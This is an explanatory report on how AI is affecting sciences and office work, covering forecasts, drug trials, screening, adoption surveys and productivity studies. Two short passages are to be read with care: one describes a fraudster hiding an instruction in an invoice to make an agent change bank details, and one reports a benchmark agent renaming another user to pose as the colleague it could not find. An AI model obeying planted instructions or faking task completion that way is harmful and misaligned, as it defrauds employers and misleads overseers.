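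DeepMind's model stayed ahead in 2026, and by September it had beaten the official forecasts of storms' paths in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. The Atlantic comparison covered only weaker storms because there hadn't been a hurricane there yet. The first, Isaias, came in October. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models first predicted it would head for south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle. DeepMind's model was worse than the centre's blended forecast at predicting Isaias's strength.

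The official forecast is hard to beat, since forecasters can look at the AI model's prediction before they make their own. They also have a reason not to follow it blindly, because a model's forecast may jump from one update to the next, and people deciding whether to evacuate need advice that doesn't change every six hours.

Forecasters accepted the DeepMind model quickly, even though they can't explain it. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told Meszaros that new models usually take years to refine and that not knowing why this one is right makes him uncomfortable. Many mathematicians feel the same about proofs they can't follow, but they want the explanation for its own sake. The public mainly wants to know where the storm will go, and everyone can see within days whether the forecast was right.

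### Simulated materials and robot laboratories

Chemists looking for new materials have less to compare their predictions with. Physicists know the laws that determine whether a crystal will hold together, but simulating them directly takes a lot of computing. DeepMind trained a system called GNoME to approximate the simulations, using about 48,000 materials already known or calculated to be stable. It proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them were stable enough to be potentially useful.

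Kohli describes this as about 800 years of scientific progress. That seems far too generous, because it counts a predicted material the same as one that has been made. He acknowledges that chemists still have to make the promising materials and test their properties. A crystal that is stable in a simulation may be impossible to make with any known recipe, or may have no use.

Automated laboratories are meant to speed up that part. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to mix and heat powders and X-rays to measure the product. Software then interprets the measurements and chooses the next recipe. Szymanski and colleagues, who built it, originally reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work.

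Leeman and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They thought the software had misread some of the X-ray patterns, and that in many other cases the product was probably a known material with its atoms arranged in a less orderly way than predicted. A-Lab's team replied that a person could have analysed the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

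Both sides could be right, since the robots did mix, heat and measure without help, and the dispute is over how the results were checked. A-Lab chose what to try next partly from its own analysis of the X-ray data, so any systematic error in that analysis would affect which recipes it tried and which it counted as successes. Adding robots would have increased the number of results but not their quality.

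*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, finds that automated chemistry works best when the goal is explicit and the range of possible experiments is limited. It works less well when a procedure has to move to another laboratory with different equipment, or when a system has to learn from failed experiments that nobody published.

### From a target to an approved drug

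The search for a new drug usually starts with a *target*, often a protein involved in a disease. AI can help with much of the work that follows, mostly before the drug reaches patients.

| Step | What people do | What AI can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Find a protein that contributes to the disease | Searching the literature and predicting the protein's shape |
| Find a molecule | Look for one that binds to the target | Suggesting candidates, so chemists test fewer |
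| Improve the molecule | Make it stronger, safer and more selective | Predicting these properties, though less reliably |
| Test it in laboratories and animals | Look for harm before any person takes it | Planning and analysis, but not the animals' response |
| Phases I to III | Give it to successively larger groups of people | Mostly paperwork and recruitment |
| Approval | A regulator weighs benefits against risks | Preparing documents |

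Clinical trials and regulatory approval for a new drug take about eight years, according to Epoch AI. A molecule found tomorrow will therefore probably not go on sale until the mid-2030s, however quickly AI finds it.

The steps before clinical trials can take much longer than the trials themselves. Epoch AI cites a study in which the median time between the start of research on a new target and the first clinical trial was 28 years. If AI halved that, it would save 14 years, which is more than all the trials take. Much of the 28 years probably passed before anyone was trying to make a drug, while biologists worked out what the target did. AI could therefore bring some treatments forward by more than a decade and still make little difference to what doctors can prescribe in 2030.

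AI could also help by sending better drugs into trials. About half of the drugs that enter each of the three trial phases fail, so only $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ get through all of them. If better molecules raised the success rate of each phase to 60%, $0.6^3 = 21.6\%$ would get through. Companies would get 73% more successful drugs from the same number of candidates, without any trial becoming shorter. Trials account for about half of drug companies' research spending, so avoiding failures would also save a lot of money.

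Nobody knows yet whether AI will raise success rates that much. One of the most encouraging results is for rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed with AI for a disease that scars the lungs. Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 on a 12-week trial with 71 patients. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and each of its four groups had fewer than 20 patients, so a few unusual patients could have had a large effect on those averages, a doubt that phase III trials are meant to settle.

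Better knowledge of protein shapes hasn't obviously led to more drug research so far. Hill and Stein looked at published tests of whether small molecules bind to proteins, one of the first steps towards a drug. They found that in the three years after AlphaFold's release, these tests didn't shift towards the proteins whose shapes it had revealed. Their data are noisy and leave out tests that drug companies keep secret. Still, the contrast with basic research suggests that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough. Biologists also need to know what a protein does in the body before it makes sense to try to block it.

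### Breast cancer screening

AI can sometimes change regulated medicine without a new drug. In Sweden, a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening included about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. For the others, AI estimated the risk of cancer from each mammogram, and one radiologist read the low-risk images while two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

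Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.1.

These percentages need some care, because doctors can count only the cancers they find. The cancers that screening misses are those diagnosed before the next screening, known as interval cancers. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

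Suppose doctors eventually diagnosed 100 cancers in the group without AI. Screening would have found about 74 of them, leaving 26 interval cancers. The AI group would have 12% fewer interval cancers, or about 23. Since those 23 would make up 19.5% of that group's cancers, the total would be about 118, of which screening would have found 95.

AI therefore helped find about 21 more cancers at screening, but there were only three fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 18 may be cancers that a later screening would have found, and finding those early is probably good for the patient. Some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those does more harm than good. It will take longer to find out whether fewer women die.

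Even so, the trial is strong evidence by the standards of AI research, because it measured results in patients rather than scores on a set of old images. AI improved detection while saving labour. Hospitals already stored mammograms digitally and doctors later learned which women had cancer, so developers had an archive to train on. Radiologists kept the final decision, which made the AI much easier to introduce than a system that diagnosed women by itself.

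The trial was still slow. Women joined it in 2021 and 2022, so the AI was several years old by the time the full results came out. Regulators and hospitals will have to decide how much a new version can differ from the old one before it needs a new trial.

### Predicting which experiments will work

Laboratories with more hypotheses than they can test would progress faster if AI could identify which ones to try. AlphaFold helps by predicting one kind of result, protein structure, from an archive of known structures. A general-purpose model would have to evaluate ideas for which no such archive exists.

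*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested six models on this kind of judgement. It used 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 to write questions about whether an advance would happen by a certain date, which method would make it possible, how to achieve it and when it would appear. It scored each model mainly on advances made public after that model's training data ended.

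The best model, GPT-5.4, chose the right method from four options 79% of the time, but it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Its predicted dates were nine and a half months too late on average.

Wu and colleagues asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a type of drug could strengthen opioid painkillers in mice without worsening their side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted that they would not, but they did. When the question was altered so that the drug would not strengthen the painkillers, GPT-5.4 predicted that researchers would find this result.

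Wu and colleagues based their yes-or-no questions on advances that did happen, so "yes" was the right answer far more often than it would be in real life. Most very specific predictions about science don't come true by a given date, so a cautious forecaster would usually say no. This mismatch may have lowered some models' scores, but it doesn't explain GPT-5.4's poor performance, because GPT-5.4 leaned towards yes overall.

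Given the same background information, people answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about AI research correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The people may have half-remembered some of the results, although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised. The comparison is also weak evidence about the best current models, because GPT-4o is very old and did much worse than GPT-5.4 at choosing the right method. GPT-5.4 is itself well behind the models of December 2026, and nobody has published the same comparison for those.

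The models' yes-or-no answers were close to chance in every science, from 46% in materials science to 52% in medicine, and also in AI research, where experiments are much quicker to check. Easy checking lets a system try many ideas and keep the good ones, but it doesn't seem to have enabled these models to predict which ideas are good, the skill that would help most where each experiment takes months.

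### Which sciences fit the argument

*AutoResearch AI*, a survey from May 2026, ranks sciences by how much of the research AI can carry out, on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 1, AI helps with separate tasks, such as summarising papers. At level 2, it does substantial parts of the research and people verify them. At level 3, AI leads and people step in when something goes wrong. At level 4, it can complete ordinary research without them. The survey finds no convincing case of reliable level 3 research in any science.

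| Field | Position | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and formal sciences | The highest, within level 2 | Choosing problems that matter |
| Chemistry and materials | Advanced level 2, with the best systems approaching 3 | Repeating results in other laboratories |
| Physics and engineering | Advanced level 2 | Instruments that drift and differ |
| Earth and environment | Up to advanced level 2 in some areas | Nobody can rerun the weather |
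| Biology | Middle to advanced level 2 | Living things vary |
| Medicine | Early to middle level 2 | Patient safety and legal responsibility |
| Economics and social science | Early to middle level 2 | Separating causes from coincidences |

The survey's ranking of the fields rests largely on judgement. The survey places each field by describing typical systems and considering how quickly and cheaply researchers can verify results, so its ranking, like the RL Feasibility Index, isn't independent evidence for the premise about checking. Every field is also somewhere in level 2, so the ranking depends on the difference between words such as "middle" and "advanced".

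The autonomy of AI systems is a poor guide to which sciences have changed. Weather forecasting belongs to a field in the middle of the table, but AI has improved forecasts and entered daily use at major weather services faster than in almost any other science. The survey gives GenCast little credit because it only makes predictions, though predictions are what people want from a weather service.

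Weather forecasting fits the four-premise argument best of the sciences considered here. Forecasts are easy to check, the records are excellent, and users can act on a better forecast the same day. Protein structure prediction fits nearly as well until biologists need to use the structure. In drug development, AI has changed the early steps far more than the supply of medicines, and in materials science it produces candidates much faster than chemists can make and test them.

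Slow testing delays adoption less when AI improves one step of an existing service than when every new product needs its own trial. In breast cancer screening, the decisive test took years and involved more than 100,000 women, but AI could still improve the results of this regulated service because it learned from old images and left the final decision to a radiologist.

The sciences that should change early are therefore those with records of the very thing people want to predict, as in weather forecasting, protein structure and mammography. Other data are not enough, even in large amounts. Biologists have the amino acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, but those sequences don't reveal which drug will help a patient. Epoch AI quotes a report by the US National Academies which found that, apart from genetic sequences and structures, reliable biological data suitable for training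 AI are scarce. Sciences that lack records of what they want to predict will mostly have to wait for data from laboratories or patients.

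## Office and enterprise operations

*Enterprise operations* means the routine work that keeps an organisation running. Much of it consists of applying written rules to records that most businesses already have, whereas many sciences lack records of this kind.

| Work | Records | A typical rule | A case the rule doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Timesheets, contracts, old payslips | Overtime pays one and a half times the usual rate | A manager who has since left promised someone a bonus |
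| Orders | Price lists, stock, customer accounts | Ship only what is in stock | A large customer wants half now and half later at today's price |
| Insurance claims | Policies, photographs, earlier claims | The policy covers storm damage | The roof may have leaked before the storm |
| Invoices | Purchase orders, delivery receipts | Pay if the documents agree | The supplier sent a substitute product |
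| Customer support | Chats, account histories | Refund within 30 days | The customer was in hospital until day 31 |
| System monitoring | Logs, alarms, past faults | Restart a server that stops responding | A restart might erase evidence of a break-in |

Several clerical jobs score near the top of the RL Feasibility Index. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give payroll clerks a score of 75, order clerks 74 and insurance claims clerks 70.

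Many businesses have digitised data but don't use AI. According to the UK government's *UK business data survey 2026*, 86% of British businesses handle digitised data, but only 41% of those use AI for anything.

### What holds the work back

Exceptions take up a much larger share of working time than of cases. Suppose a clerk spends one minute on each of nine ordinary invoices and 20 minutes on a tenth that is an exception. An agent that handles all the ordinary invoices perfectly saves only nine of the 29 minutes, or 31%.

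Permissions are a problem for AI agents because companies divide power among their staff. The person who adds a new supplier to the system usually can't also approve payments to it, so stealing takes two people. An agent that does both jobs removes that protection. The agent also reads documents from strangers, so a fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice telling it to change the supplier's bank details. A company can limit what the agent may do, but then a person has to finish the job.

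Liability depends on who a mistake harms. If an agent wrongly pays an insurance claim, the insurer loses some money, but wrongly refusing one may leave a family unable to repair its house, and the insurer may have to defend the decision in court.

Clerks also know things that nobody has written down, such as which supplier always bills late. A company may have to record this knowledge, retrain staff and change its procedures before AI is much use. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) points out that this kind of investment takes time and money without producing an immediate, measurable gain. The gain may also be small, because some of the jobs that suit AI best are poorly paid.

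### Whether 97% accuracy is enough

In a hypothetical company, an agent handles 10,000 invoices and gets 97% right, making 300 errors. The company then compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, which catches two thirds of the errors and misses the other 100. This check finds wrong prices and quantities, but it doesn't detect a wrong tax category or a payment sent to the wrong bank account.

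If a clerk costs $5 an invoice and the agent costs $0.50, the company saves $45,000. Matching catches 200 errors, which cost $15 each to correct, or $3,000 in total. That leaves $42,000 to pay for the 100 errors that remain.

| Average cost of a remaining error | Total cost of the 100 errors | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,000 | Saves $40,000 |
| $420 | $42,000 | Breaks even |
| $2,000 | $200,000 | Loses $158,000 |

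The same agent is ready for use at a company where each error costs $20, but far from ready at one where each error costs $2,000. Even if its accuracy rose to 99%, it would still make about 33 errors, and the second company would lose about $23,000.

Clerks make mistakes too. If they would have left 60 errors themselves, the agent adds only 40, and the company breaks even at $1,050 an error instead of $420. A company that has never measured its clerks' accuracy can't work this out, and may hold the agent to a standard its staff don't meet.

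A single mistaken payment could also be disastrous, which an average doesn't show. The company could have clerks handle the 500 largest invoices for an extra $2,250. If errors are equally common on large and small invoices, this would prevent only about five of the agent's remaining errors, but those could be the most expensive ones.

### Measured effects on office work

Economists have measured AI's effect especially carefully in customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by chat. An AI tool suggested replies, which they could ignore. On average, the tool helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour, so 87 people with the tool could do the work of 100 without it.

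The staff helped small businesses with accounting and other business software, which was harder than handling simple refunds. Their chats lasted 40 minutes on average, according to the first version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper. Because their employer introduced the tool gradually, the researchers could compare people who had it with people who were still waiting. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but much stronger than comparing enthusiasts who adopt the tool with sceptics who don't.

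Newer and less skilled staff became faster and gave better answers, while the most skilled became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. People with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as people with more than six months' experience who didn't. This is probably because the model had learned from recorded chats how the best staff handled problems, including things they might have found hard to explain. Unwritten knowledge is therefore less of an obstacle when people reveal it in what they type.

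Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gains were largest for moderately rare problems. Staff had seen few of these, but the system had enough examples to learn from. AI may therefore help with many exceptions, but not with very rare ones.

The study used an early language model that advised people, so it provides little evidence about agents that answer customers on their own. It also wasn't designed to measure effects on jobs.

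*Human + AI in Accounting* (Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, 2025) reported that accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and spent about 8.5% less of their time on routine data entry. Firms that used AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. These figures probably exaggerate AI's effect, because accountants who choose to use it may already be more efficient or work for better-organised firms.

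*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* describes a randomised experiment in which thousands of office workers had an equal chance of getting an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers found no change in the amount or kind of work they did. Workers can get through email faster on their own, but changing who does what requires colleagues to agree.

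Who benefits from AI may depend on whether the employer tells people to use it. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas finds that AI tends to narrow the gap between strong and weak workers when an experiment gives everyone the same task and tool. When people decide for themselves, those with better judgement benefit more. The support study's large gains for beginners might therefore not appear in an office that just gives everyone a chatbot.

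Company-wide effects have been much smaller. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

This is compatible with the support study. If support staff are 5% of a firm's workforce and become 15% more productive, the firm saves about 0.65% of its labour, which an executive could easily miss. The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%, while their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

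### Agents in simulated offices and on paid work

*TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark from December 2024, tests agents in a simulated software company with a chat program, shared files and simulated colleagues. The best agent at the time completed 24% of the 175 tasks. It completed about 30% of the software engineering tasks, but only one of 12 in finance and none of 15 in administration. In one task, an agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

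Agents have improved so much since then that these scores no longer reflect what they can do, but the difference between the kinds of work is still informative. All the tasks had graders and were done on computers, and people would generally find the office tasks easier. AI companies had trained their models much more heavily on code, which probably explains much of the difference. This supports the view that money and attention helped put coding ahead of office work.

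The *Remote Labor Index*, from October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5% of them. That result is out of date, and the index is not a good test of clerical work because many of the projects involved design, animation or architecture.

The newest evidence seems inconsistent. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra can do anything a person can do on a computer, yet the models have not met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Both could be true, since an agent may be able to operate every program in an office without being able to tell what the people there want done.

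### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, about 10% said so. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the new wording alone raised the figure to about 17%.

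Healthcare's AI use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's consultancy page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses the Bureau's data. After that, an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new wording seems to have made little difference so far, since the figure was 25.0% at the start of November.

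Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they count different businesses or a different kind of use. ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that about 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that a separate UK government survey found a rise from 16% to 32% in a year. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses that pay for AI above half. Its data seem to come from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, and Ramp's customers may not be typical.

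| Source | Businesses | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | Any use in the past two weeks | 25% |
| UK government, from Ingham | UK businesses | Use of AI | 32% |
| ONS | UK businesses with at least ten employees | At least one AI technology | About 35% |
| FRED Blog | Probably Ramp's customers | Paying for AI | More than 50% |
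| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries whose executives answered | Active use | 69% |

The official American figure for AI use is the share of firms that use it, so a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 30,000. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a longer Census questionnaire that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. Around 18% of firms used AI, but those firms had 32% of all employees.

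Differences between industries fit the premise about digital records fairly well. In May 2026, about 40% of businesses in the information sector and 34% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). AI use in health care is slightly above the national average, although much of the work is physical. Nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and similar services, which do more of their work on paper or screens.

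Use within firms doesn't fit the premise about checking nearly as well. Bonney and colleagues found that, among firms that use AI, the most common areas were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Workers mostly use generative AI to write or edit text. Nobody can score an advertising slogan as exactly as a payroll, but a person can reject a bad slogan in seconds, before it does any harm. Firms may therefore care less about whether a computer can check the work than about how much trouble a mistake causes.

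### Trying AI and rebuilding a process

Most of these surveys count a business as an AI user whether it asks a chatbot to improve its emails or has reorganised its whole claims department around agents. Improving emails requires only a subscription, while reorganising the department requires deciding which claims an agent may settle, who takes over the others, how to catch mistakes and what the clerks will do instead.

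Far fewer firms have gone that far. Two thirds of the AI users in the Census data said they used AI only to help with tasks, so at most 34% had replaced any. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Multiplying the shares gives an upper limit on the firms that had replaced more than a few:

$$0.18 \times 0.34 \times 0.29 \approx 0.018$$

So fewer than 2% of American firms had done this by early 2026. The real figure then was probably lower, because some of the 34% may have used AI only to create new tasks. It may be higher now, since agents have improved a great deal. Only about 10% of the businesses the Bureau contacted answered the questionnaire.

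British surveys also find that businesses often adopt AI without using it extensively. The average business that uses AI has only 1.6 AI tools, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption*. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that, of 1,320 micro and small businesses, 21% used AI regularly and 6% had made it part of daily work across the business.

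Few businesses say AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census data Tabarrok cites, 2.3% said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months and 2.0% said AI had reduced it. These are probably percentages of the firms that use AI, because 5.4% reported a change two years earlier, when only about 5% of all firms used it. If they are percentages of all firms, then about 11% of the firms that use AI, rather than 2.0%, said it had reduced their employment.

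Bonney and colleagues found that job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more functions and had invested more in changing their operations. After accounting for these differences, the researchers found no clear link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. Firms already planning cuts may also invest more in AI, so AI may not be the cause. If it is, today's employment figures mostly reflect firms that have barely begun to make these changes.

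People often explain the lack of visible effects by saying that 95% of AI pilots fail. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from business leaders and public accounts of more than 300 AI projects. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use.

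The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, 5 out of 20 succeeded, so the failure rate was 75%. For general-purpose chatbots, 50% of organisations had piloted one and 40% had put one into use, a success rate of 80%. The sample was small and not random. A project counted as a success only if it had a lasting, measurable effect, so a pilot that saved time without changing the accounts could count as a failure.

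A 75% failure rate would still be high, but how much it matters depends on what the pilots cost. A company that spends $50,000 on each of four pilots and saves $1 million a year from the one that works has done very well. The report provides stronger evidence that companies found specialised tools hard to introduce in early 2025 than that the tools were useless.

### Control rooms

Some operational jobs look easy to train AI for, but mistakes in them are much more serious than a wrong invoice. A power plant operator monitors pressures and temperatures and adjusts the equipment. A power dispatcher directs electricity around the grid and keeps supply equal to demand from moment to moment.

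Jobs like these score high on trainability but low on the usual exposure index. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink find that occupations with this pattern, which also include counsellors, make up 3.3% of American positions. People in them earn about $76,000 on average, below the average for all positions in the data, and few are managers.

A high score doesn't mean that an AI can be shown to be safe. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that an agent mishandles fewer than one emergency in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of handling $n$ emergencies without a failure would be $0.999^n$, which falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches about 3,000. A plant that has one serious emergency a year would need about 3,000 years to collect that much evidence.

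A simulator can run 3,000 emergencies in a day, but only of kinds that engineers have thought of, and real accidents often combine several faults in a way that nobody planned for. Software tests have the same weakness, but a bad software change, unlike an explosion, is usually reversible.

Ordinary control systems already do much of the routine work in a modern plant. The people who remain are there largely for unusual situations, so AI would have to take over the hardest part of the job to replace them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge also pointed out that operators who only watch a machine get less practice at running it, but still have to take over when something has gone badly wrong.

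AI will probably enter control rooms as an adviser, as it did in breast cancer screening. It could spot an unusual vibration or suggest a cheaper way to balance the grid. A person would make the decision, and a separate system would shut the plant down if a reading left the safe range. Operators could benefit from AI early and still keep their jobs for a long time.

### Ordinary work or research

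Even if offices change later than mathematics or software, they may matter more to the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued this in March 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (research and development). Both later helped found Mechanize, which sells practice environments, so they now have a commercial interest in the idea.

Their case starts with the small share of past growth that came from research. US labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. By official estimates, private research contributed 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public research, bringing the total to 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. Much of the rest came from more and better equipment, and factors such as improved management and learning on the job.

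The economy's output rises by an estimated 0.6% for each 1% increase in labour, five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Doubling all labour would then multiply output by $2^{0.6} \approx 1.52$, and doubling research by only $2^{0.12} \approx 1.09$. Companies also keep only part of the benefit of their research, because others copy it, so they have less reason to use AI for research.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that by the time AI can do a scientist's whole job, it will already have taken over many ordinary jobs. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others involved work such as handling samples or directing long studies.

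*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of this but argues that research on AI itself is a special case. AI researchers are very well paid, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the first AI workers are expensive. Failed attempts matter less in their work, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. The work is also lightly regulated. AI companies know this job better than any other and have their own records of it. The reply adds that governments may care more about research on chips and weapons than about overall growth.

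While AI workers are scarce and expensive, each one could add about four times as much to the economy in research as in ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett say that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Adding workers worth 1% of the general wage bill would raise output by 0.6%. The same money would expand research labour by 20%, which by their estimate would eventually raise output by about $20\% \times 0.12 = 2.4\%$. This comparison is rough, since research also needs equipment and takes years to affect output. Ordinary work would add more value in total only once AI workers are plentiful.

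Events since March 2025 favour the reply on timing. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and METR thinks it accounts for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's model development. Few businesses, by contrast, report that AI has changed their headcount. Erdil and Barnett had expected AI progress to come mainly from more computing power, but METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Their forecast about whole research jobs could still be right, because people still choose the questions and run the laboratories.

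They may also be right about total value even if they are wrong about timing. Suppose AI raises productivity by 50% this year in a small field that produces 1% of the economy's output, and by 10% five years later in office work. If office work accounts for 12% of output, about its share of American workers, its gain would add about 1.2% to total output, compared with 0.5% from the small field.

| | Small early field | Office work |
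|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy | 1% | 12% |
| Gain in productivity | 50% | 10% |
| Added to total output each year | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Total added after 8 years | 4.0% of a year's output | 3.6% |
| Total added after 9 years | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Office work starts improving five years after the small field and improves a fifth as much, but its gains still overtake the small field's in the ninth year. The comparison leaves out any effect the small field has on other fields. If the small field is AI research, and its progress is why office work improves in year six instead of year ten, some of the gain counted under office work should be credited to AI research.
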